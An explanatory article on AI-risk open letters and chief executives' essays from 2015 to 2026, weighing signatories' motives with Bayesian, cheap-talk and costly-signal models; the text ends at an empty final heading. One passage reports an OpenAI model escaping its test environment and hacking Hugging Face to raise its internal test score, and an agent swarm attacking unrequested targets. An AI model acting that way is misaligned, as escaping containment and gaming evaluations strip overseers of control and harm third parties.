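# Public statements on AI risk signed by industry leaders: motives, credibility and effect on regulation

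## The statements, who signed them and what they asked for

Public statements on AI risk are open letters, short declarations and essays in which people who build or study artificial intelligence warn that it could cause catastrophic harm. Academics and campaigners organised the early ones. Since 2023 the heads and senior scientists of the companies that build the most capable systems have signed several while continuing to develop those systems. In 2026 they published their own statements, which often asked governments to act.

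Critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies. Regulation may burden small rivals more than large firms, warnings about AI's immense power may also advertise it, and talk of extinction may distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about people. Defenders answer that the signatories believe what they sign, and that some of their companies lost time or money because of the warnings.

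A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. The usual examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. *Regulatory capture* means steering regulation to serve the regulated firms rather than the public, as when an established company obtains a licensing rule that it can afford and a newcomer cannot. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may download and run, so its developer cannot recall it. *Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to develop their successors. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each improved system speeds up work on the next.

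### From research priorities to a prohibition, 2015 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the earliest of these statements. It drafted "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" for AI researchers, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico and made it public on 12 January 2015. The more than 150 original signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They signed four paragraphs stating that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty and asking for research on avoiding its pitfalls, but not for regulation. A twelve-page annex listed the research, from proving that software meets its specification to keeping control of a system that goes wrong. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder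 of the institute, wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligent machines and those who, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought the press had given the field an unfairly bad name. Because both camps could sign the text, a signature reveals little about how much danger the signatory saw. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic also means little, since neither existed yet.

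The Future of Life Institute published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They cited AI-generated propaganda, extreme automation of jobs and a society-wide loss of control, and they called for regulation, independent audits before training, and tracking of large pools of computing power. The institute proposed basing the threshold for the pause on the amount of computation in a training run, a rough measure of a model's power. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. One AI company head, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, also signed.

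The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates declined to sign because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that six months was far too short and that the halt should have no end date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers would have had little to study in the time gained.

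The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested such a short text because it could draw wider agreement than a full letter. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier to speak openly about extreme risks. The signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Bill Gates, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, more than a hundred professors of AI, and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign.

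In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did public figures from outside the field, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis again did not sign.

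Between 2023 and 2025, the heads of the three companies signed the one statement that required nothing of them and did not sign the two that would have stopped part of their work. Self-interest could explain this, but so could a belief that the danger is real and a blanket halt is unworkable, a position Amodei has since defended in print.

### Two letters in July 2026

In the summer of 2026 companies and their staff took over from non-profits in organising the statements. The first letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", is dated 24 July. Microsoft coordinated it and 235 companies signed, including the chip maker Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways no outsider can detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points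 of failure, whereas a wide community can inspect and repair an open-weight model. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. Willison interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limit on open-weight models.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a reply denying that it had ever advocated such a ban, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and repeated its fear that others would misuse capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The open-weights letter belongs with the earlier documents because its signatories also argued from safety, although it is hardly a warning in the same sense and they reached the opposite conclusion about what government should do.

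The pacing petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories at launch, all employees of leading AI companies; there were 1,324 when Willison wrote a few days later. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They feared that AI systems would speed up AI development until nobody could understand or control the result. Days earlier, an OpenAI model had illustrated this concern by breaking out of the closed environment in which the company was testing it and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to raise its score on an internal test.

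Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google; and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite position, telling the *New York Times* that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

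The signatories asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Among the immediate objections collected by The Next Web, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, remarked that the companies "could just stop". The signatories had already partly answered both men by conceding that no company or country will slow down alone. That is a fair reply to the demand that one company give up the race, but a weaker one where a precaution would require only a moderate sacrifice from a company acting alone.

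The Next Web also accused many of the same firms of championing openness one week and asking for ways to slow development the next. The charge fits OpenAI best, because it backed both texts. Meta supported the open-weights letter as a company, but only some of its employees, not the company itself, signed the pacing petition. Anthropic took the same side throughout. The two requests also don't flatly contradict each other, since a government could leave today's open-weight models alone and still develop ways to slow automated research. They would conflict later, once a model capable of doing that research was already on thousands of private machines.

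### The chief executives' own texts

Amodei had asked for a law before the petition appeared. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he published an essay and a policy framework calling for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. On 12 September he went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

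Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, he wrote, chiefly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands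 in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

He defines "pacing" as companies taking enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with third parties confirming the result. It does not mean halting training. Altman supported the essay publicly; Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes him as writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

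The second part came on 30 November, after the companies and the White House had agreed a voluntary accord on similar lines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation for companies at or near the frontier. The fullest summary of its five principles is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report:

1. Developers would assess risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before public release, and would disclose serious incidents.
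2. A government agency, or a third party with government approval, would test and audit models. The authorities could block release, training or internal use where the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to that of an employee.
4. After training a markedly more capable model, a developer would wait some 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
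5. The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without the safety and security measures appropriate to that level.

Amodei added two conditions that bear on the charge of regulatory capture. He wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies that complied with it to remain liable for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care. Firms seeking lenient rules usually want a single national standard that overrides state law and protects them from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both conditions but doubted that the first two principles would constrain developers much, since a developer could write a risk report that satisfied the law but disclosed little.

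Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third claim. As thezvi pointed out, these arguments leave open whether Amodei would welcome a pause that bound every country. Only the first depends on others continuing to build AI. Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic was taking alone, the main one being a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

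OpenAI published its own text a few hours later. *People must remain in control of the future*, which carries the names of Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself, treats limits on superintelligence as a condition of human control. The first of its two principles is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these may rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond understanding, according to a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The second principle is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

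NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposed yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. If a test text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token before seeing it, then perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and proposed using it with other evaluations. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a developer splits that text into tokens, so companies would need a common test before they could share a threshold. For passing the first threshold, OpenAI emphasized monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Altman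 called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal.

### What was asked, and in what capacity

| Document | Date | Who signed, and as what | Request | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | January 2015 | Individuals | Research on making AI robust and beneficial | AI researchers |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Individuals | A halt of at least six months to training above GPT-4 | All AI laboratories |
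| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Individuals, including three heads of frontier developers | None beyond "a global priority" | Nobody in particular |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Individuals | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody in particular |
| Open-weights letter | 24 July 2026 | Companies | Policy that leaves room for open-weight models and distillation | US policymakers |
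| Pacing petition | 28 July 2026 | Company staff; Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it | Support for tools to slow automated AI research | US government |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier" | 12 September 2026 | Amodei, as chief executive | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies and states | Frontier developers and governments |
| The same, Part 2 | 30 November 2026 | Amodei, as chief executive | A law on five principles | US legislators |
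| "People must remain in control of the future" | 30 November 2026 | Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | Shared standards and limits on superintelligence | Other developers |

The statements asked for different things, though people on both sides of the argument tend to speak of "the warnings" as if they were one. To accuse a company of regulatory capture, a critic has to identify a rule that the company wants, and the extinction statement contains none. Anyone who suspects its corporate signatories of self-interest has to look for another benefit, such as publicity, or for a rule they sought elsewhere with the statement as support. The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence do contain rules, but these would have most restricted the very companies whose heads declined to sign. Part 2 of Amodei's essay is the best test case because it specifies duties in enough detail to examine who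 would bear them. Those duties would apply to Anthropic and its nearest competitors but not to small firms far from the frontier. A competitor that publishes open weights near the frontier might find them harder to meet than Anthropic would, since it cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

It also matters whether people sign for themselves or for a company. Hinton had left Google a few weeks before the extinction statement appeared, so he could speak without answering to an employer. Zhao's signature on the pacing petition commits Zhao but not Meta, as Zuckerberg made clear the same day. When a company endorses a text in its own name, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in July 2026, outsiders can hold that endorsement against its later lobbying and products.

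### Motive, credibility and effect

People who argue about these documents conflate three questions: why a person or company signed, whether a warning from that source should make a listener think the danger is greater, and whether the statement changed what the press, the public or lawmakers paid attention to or decided.

Knowing why someone signed a statement does not establish whether the statement is credible. A manufacturer who would profit from a safety rule may describe a real hazard accurately, and a scientist with nothing to sell may be sincerely mistaken. Credibility does not determine effect either, because governments ignore sound warnings and sometimes act on poor ones. It is equally hard to infer motive from effect. A law that suits large companies may have passed for reasons unrelated to anything they signed, and companies that supported a failed bill may still have wanted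 an advantage from it. Motives can also differ among signatories of the same statement. Altman and the pandemic specialists who signed the extinction statement, for example, may have had different reasons for doing so.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, and Part 2 was Amodei's first major essay after the listing. The timing supports two opposite accounts of his motive. Readers could conclude that he was impressing new shareholders with the power of his product, or that he was telling them, eleven days after the listing, that the next product would be late.

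Another objection hardly depends on motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he disputed whether the industry should police itself, and whether the head of the company then winning the race was the right person to set its pace.

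## When a warning from an interested party is informative

Anthropic's stock-market listing is just as likely if Amodei was advertising his product as if he was warning people about it, so it gives no reason to prefer either explanation. A policymaker can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to calculate how much a signature should count when the signatory has something to gain.

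### How much one signature should count

Suppose a policymaker puts the chance that AI poses a severe risk at 20%, and an executive then signs a public warning. How far the policymaker should move depends on how likely she was to sign if the risk is severe and how likely she was to sign if it is not. With R for "the risk is severe" and W for "she signs the warning", the rule is:

P(R | W) = P(W | R) P(R) / [P(W | R) P(R) + P(W | not R) P(not R)]

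Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a risk is severe, and then an executive signs a public warning about it. If she would sign with probability 0.9 when the risk is severe and 0.3 when it is not, the policymaker's estimate should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. But if signing is also good for business, she might sign with probability 0.8 even when the risk is not severe, and the estimate should rise only to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%. The policymaker can discount her signature without thinking that she is lying, because she would probably have signed anyway.

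By the same arithmetic, refusals are more informative than signatures in an industry with commercial reasons to sign. In the 0.9 and 0.8 case, an executive who declines lowers the estimate from 20% to about 11%, while her signature would have raised it by only two points. This holds only if she had the same reasons to sign as everyone else. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the extinction statement, worked for Meta, which favoured releasing its models' weights and had less to gain from alarm.

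A sincere warning can also be weak evidence. Suppose an executive signs if and only if she believes the risk is severe, and she believes this 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. Her signature raises the policymaker's estimate of the probability that the risk is severe from 20% to 33%. Proof that the heads of AI companies mean what they sign would therefore not show how well they judge the danger.

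### What survives when talk is free

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. The extinction statement is close to a pure case, since its signatories promised nothing and asked for no particular rule. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of how much an informed but biased adviser can convey through such messages to someone who knows about the bias.

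In the simplest version of the model, the sender is a company that knows how dangerous AI is. The receiver is a government that doesn't know this, hears the company's message and chooses how strictly to regulate. The danger, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The government wants the strictness of regulation, a, to match θ, and its loss is (θ − a)². The company wants regulation at θ + b, and its loss is (θ + b − a)². The company's bias, b, is positive if it wants stricter rules than the danger warrants.

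Exact reports can't be credible in this setting. If the government took the company's figures at face value, a company that knew the danger to be 0.40 would report 0.40 + b. The government would anticipate this and discount the report, and the company would exaggerate further. A coarse report of the range in which the danger lies can be credible, because moving up to the next range would overshoot what the company itself wants. At each cut-off between ranges, the company must be indifferent between the government's responses on either side. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives from this condition that each range is 4b longer than the one below it, and that j different messages are possible only if b is less than 1 / (2j(j − 1)). *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for the largest possible number of messages: −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up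 to a whole number.

With b = 0.05, the company can credibly send at most three distinct messages, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. The government responds to each with the midpoint of its range, about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. With b = 0.25, the company would say the same thing whatever it knew, and the government would ignore it. Economists call this babbling.

| Company's bias b | Most messages that can survive | Cut-offs between them | Reduction in the government's expected loss |
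|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0% |

So a moderately biased adviser is worth listening to, and showing that a company has a commercial motive is not enough to dismiss what it says, because the size of the motive matters. An open letter also conveys less information than the model allows, because a person can only sign it or not. With b = 0.20, a company would sign whenever the danger exceeded 0.10. A signature would raise the government's average estimate only from 0.50 to 0.55, while a refusal would lower it to 0.05. As in the Bayesian example, a refusal would shift the estimate much more than a signature.

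Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, adds two results that bear on public warnings. The first is that babbling, where messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, is always a possible outcome, even between parties who want the same thing. An honest warning therefore achieves nothing if officials have come to treat all such letters as noise. The second is that a sender who wants the same yes-or-no decision whatever the facts can convey nothing about them. Some critics see the AI companies this way, as firms that would ask for licensing whether or not AI was dangerous.

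Even such a sender may be believable when it makes comparisons. Wolitzky's example is a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company that always wants more alarm about AI might still rank the dangers honestly, for example by putting cyberattacks above biological weapons. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, because even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says. A company that sold protection against cyberattacks would have a stronger preference than that for ranking them first.

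The basic model also assumes that the receiver knows b. Policymakers do not know how much a frontier developer gains when people fear its products, or even whether it wants more or less regulation on balance.

An interested party that expects to issue more warnings might be more careful, since it wants to be believed later. But a concern for reputation makes people careful only if their audience eventually learns whether they were right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who sees how well an AI system performs only if she accepts its assurances and gives it the task. Acting on a warning of catastrophe also affects what the audience can learn, but in the opposite way. If governments act and no catastrophe follows, nobody can easily tell whether the precautions worked or the warning was false.

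### Signals that cost something

In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) contrasts messages that do not directly affect the sender's payoff with the signals Michael Spence analysed in the 1970s, which do. In his best-known example, education, Spence assumed that a degree does not make workers more productive but is harder for less able students to obtain. If it is hard enough, only able students will get one, so employers can infer ability from a degree.

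A *costly signal* works because an insincere sender would find it too expensive to imitate. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to any AI company. An insincere company expects a product delay to cost it 14 in lost sales. A sincere company puts the cost at 6, because it thinks an early release might cause a disaster for which it would have to pay. Only the sincere company will delay. But if a delay costs both companies 6, both will delay, and observers will learn nothing from it, even though the sacrifice is real. A costly act therefore supports a company's warning only if the act would cost more for a company that did not believe the warning.

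Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a security and technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. They distinguish four kinds, which Quek derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on its keeping its word. The table pairs CSET's examples with an obvious way for an insincere company to escape each cost.

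| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Way of escaping the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | Word the promise so loosely that nobody can prove a breach |
| Sunk costs | Now, whether or not it keeps its word | Large investments in facilities for testing | Relabel spending that it had planned anyway |
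| Instalment costs | Later, whether or not it keeps its word | Continuing verification of AI systems | Stop paying once attention has moved on |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Choose spending that also improves the product |

CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements for algorithms among the sunk costs. They are a cost for a government that imposes them on its own industry, but a large company that asks for them may gain overall if smaller competitors would struggle to comply. In that case, the request is not evidence that the company is sincere.

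Quek tested how people respond to the four kinds in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. A sunk cost of 10 raised the average rating from 3.42 to 4.27, but a threat with a cost of 2 was no more credible than one with no cost. Tied hands produced the same pattern. Instalment costs had a weaker effect, and even a cost of 10 did not clearly make the threat more credible. Credibility rose at each step only with reducible costs, from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at a cost of 2 and 4.95 at a cost of 10.

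These results suggest that people may believe a company that makes a token sacrifice no more than one that makes none, though an imaginary border dispute is very different from AI policy. The comparison between kinds of cost is also unreliable. A threat with a cost of 0 is the same threat in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the wording. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. The experiments also measured whether people believed a signal but did not test whether they were right to believe it.

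Tied hands matter most for the chief executives' texts, because these consist largely of promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such promises are weak where AI is concerned. They consider how the United States might assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identify two obstacles. First, the gains from breaking the promise may grow so large that any penalty fixed today looks trivial, so an aggressive state could feign restraint and wait. Second, the state's aims may change as new people take office or the same people get used to power.

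Both obstacles apply to companies. A developer that promises to stop will have to keep its word when its models are worth most, possibly under a different board. Anthropic has promised to stop if it no longer believes that careful developers can build advanced AI safely. This promise has a further weakness because it depends on the company's own belief. Outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had stopped believing this and carried on, so they would have little chance to punish it.

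### Statements against interest

Even a statement that takes no money or effort to make can be credible if it runs against the speaker's interest. American courts generally exclude second-hand testimony, but they make an exception for certain statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. Wolitzky notes a similar idea in the cheap-talk model, where it seems natural that a sender who wants the receiver to choose a high number can credibly "confess" to the lowest one.

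Much of the public force of the extinction statement came from the company heads who signed it, who seemed to be speaking against their own interest. Manufacturers don't usually say that their products might help to cause human extinction. But whether such a warning goes against a company's interest depends on what the company stands to gain or lose. If it mainly fears regulation, its warnings are more credible than its reassurances, which one would expect to hear anyway. If it gains from regulation or from a reputation for building immensely powerful systems, its reassurances deserve more belief than its warnings.

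More specific statements are easier to classify. When the signatories of the open-weights letter and Anthropic exchanged statements on open-weight models in July 2026, each side stressed the dangers that suited its business. A listener would learn more if a company that releases open weights conceded how easily criminals can misuse them, or if a closed developer conceded how little outsiders can check. Amodei also insists that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. This is closer to a statement against interest than his general warnings are, because liability would expose Anthropic to lawsuits and calling for it does not advertise Claude.

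Signatories also have personal interests, which can differ from their employer's. An employee who holds shares has a financial stake in how investors interpret a warning. Shengjia Zhao's signature on the pacing petition went against the public position of Meta's chief executive. It is therefore more surprising and, other things being equal, more informative than a signature from an Anthropic employee, whose company had endorsed the text.

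### A thousand signatures from a few firms

The 1,134 signatures that the pacing petition had at launch are not independent pieces of evidence, because colleagues share information, managers, incentives and friends. If they were independent, and each was as strong as in the first example above, where an executive was three times as likely to sign if the risk was severe, ten signatures would multiply the odds of severe risk by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. But once one employee has signed, another might sign with probability 0.95 if the risk is severe and 0.90 if it isn't. The second signature would then raise the estimate only from 43% to 44%.

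If n people estimate the same quantity with errors of the same typical size, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. With 1,134 people and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives about ten independent estimates. Adding more signatories from the same companies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people sign. Nobody has measured ρ for AI company staff, but a value near zero would be surprising among people who read the same internal results and own shares in the same few firms.

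The number of signatures also means little without the number of people who saw the text and declined to sign. A thousand signatures would be much stronger evidence of broad agreement inside the companies if 1,200 people had seen the text than if many thousands had.

Conflicting interests among the senders can make up for some of this. Wolitzky considers a receiver with two informed advisers who report separately. If the receiver responds to any contradiction between them with a decision that both dislike, neither gains by lying while the other is truthful, and the receiver can learn everything they know. He calls the simplest version illustrative and not necessarily realistic. The scheme depends on separate reports, but the signatories of an open letter agree to a text they have all read. Companies with opposed interests would be much more persuasive if they reached the same conclusion separately.

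The signatories of the extinction statement were more independent than those of the pacing petition, because most of the academics and outside specialists among them had no AI company to promote. But independent signatories tend to know less about the newest systems. A specialist in pandemics, for example, has little first-hand knowledge of what an unreleased model can do, and the people who have that knowledge mostly work for the company that built it.

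### Acts an insincere firm would avoid

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's declarations of ethical intent cannot work as signals on their own, because a company can easily issue them without behaving ethically. She suggests asking how hard a signal is to send without doing what it stands for. This question is also useful for judging whatever accompanies a signature, and it has to be repeated from time to time because companies learn which signals regulators reward.

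A signed warning and a sacrifice by the signer can reinforce each other. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) models a sender who can use both cheap talk, which carries no penalty for misreporting, and a second message, which does. When the penalty is very small, the model is close to one of pure cheap talk. For AI companies, this suggests looking at how much a company sacrifices when it issues a warning before reading much into the wording.

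Suppose an observer thinks a signatory company is as likely to be sincere as not, and that a sincere company would have a 50% chance of delaying a finished and profitable model, while an insincere one would have a 5% chance. If the company delays, the observer's confidence in its sincerity should rise from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't delay, that confidence should fall only to 34%, because many sincere companies would also go ahead, for instance because they feared that a less careful competitor would overtake them. A delay is this informative only if the model was ready. A company gives up nothing when it postpones a product because it lacks computing power or has found a fault that customers would notice.

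Evidence that outsiders can check avoids much of the problem of motive. As Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, economists distinguish cheap talk from models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. If a developer let independent evaluators repeat a test in which its model helped to plan an attack, it would give policymakers a reason for concern that did not depend on trusting the developer. The evaluators would need to choose some of the tests and be free to publish; otherwise, the company could still select what the public saw.

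An insincere company would not give others the power to stop it, accept liability it could have escaped, or privately ask legislators for the same strict terms it recommends in public. Above all, it would not support a rule that burdens it more than its competitors, since neither wanting publicity nor wanting to hold back rivals would lead a company to do that.

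## Commercial reasons for a company to warn about its own product

Critics usually allege three commercial motives for an AI company to warn about its own product: burdening rivals, advertising and distraction. A fourth possible motive is that the company wants to stop racing its competitors but would lose too much if it stopped alone. A company could have several of these motives and also be sincerely afraid, but each motive would lead it to ask for different things.

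### Rules that cost rivals more

After Amodei published his September essay, Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A columnist replied in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that the economist George Stigler had addressed this question half a century earlier. Stigler concluded in 1971 that regulation in general "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). A government can do things for a company that the company can't do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out or hampering substitutes. If a rule is worth a fortune to a few firms and costs each consumer a few dollars, the firms have a strong reason to lobby for it and consumers have little reason to resist.

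The Townhall opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses American airlines as an example. In 40 years, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could operate, never approved a new major long-distance airline (a "trunk carrier").

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called *raising rivals' costs*, in which a company can gain even from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a subscription that costs it $15 to provide. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per subscription and $4 to its competitors' costs. The competitors raise their prices, and the market price rises to $22. The company's margin grows from $5 to $6, so it profits from the rule as long as it doesn't lose many customers. It doesn't have to drive its rivals out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

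An annual safety audit costs about the same however much a company sells, so it mainly deters small companies. The table uses an assumed fixed cost of $5 million a year.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption spares the smallest company this cost, but a company at the threshold still pays a share of its revenue a hundred times as large as the largest company does. The exemption also gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay small or sell themselves to a larger firm, because growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would add $5 million in costs for $2 million in extra sales.

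Even so, 1% of revenue is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which is hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Fixed compliance costs would therefore do little to stop a serious challenger to OpenAI or Anthropic. They would most hurt companies far from the frontier, which a well-placed threshold would exempt. A frontier developer that wanted to hold back its closest rivals would need a rule that suited its own way of working, such as a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release.

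In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, used bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South to explain why legislators pass rules that help particular firms. Baptists supplied the moral argument for the bans, and bootleggers also favoured them because they stopped legal competition for a day. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, with worried researchers as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Yandle's explanation doesn't require the two groups to conspire, or the Baptists to be wrong about alcohol. It works less well where one person may belong to both groups, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic would if he feared the technology and also gained from the rules he proposed.

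### Three versions of the capture charge

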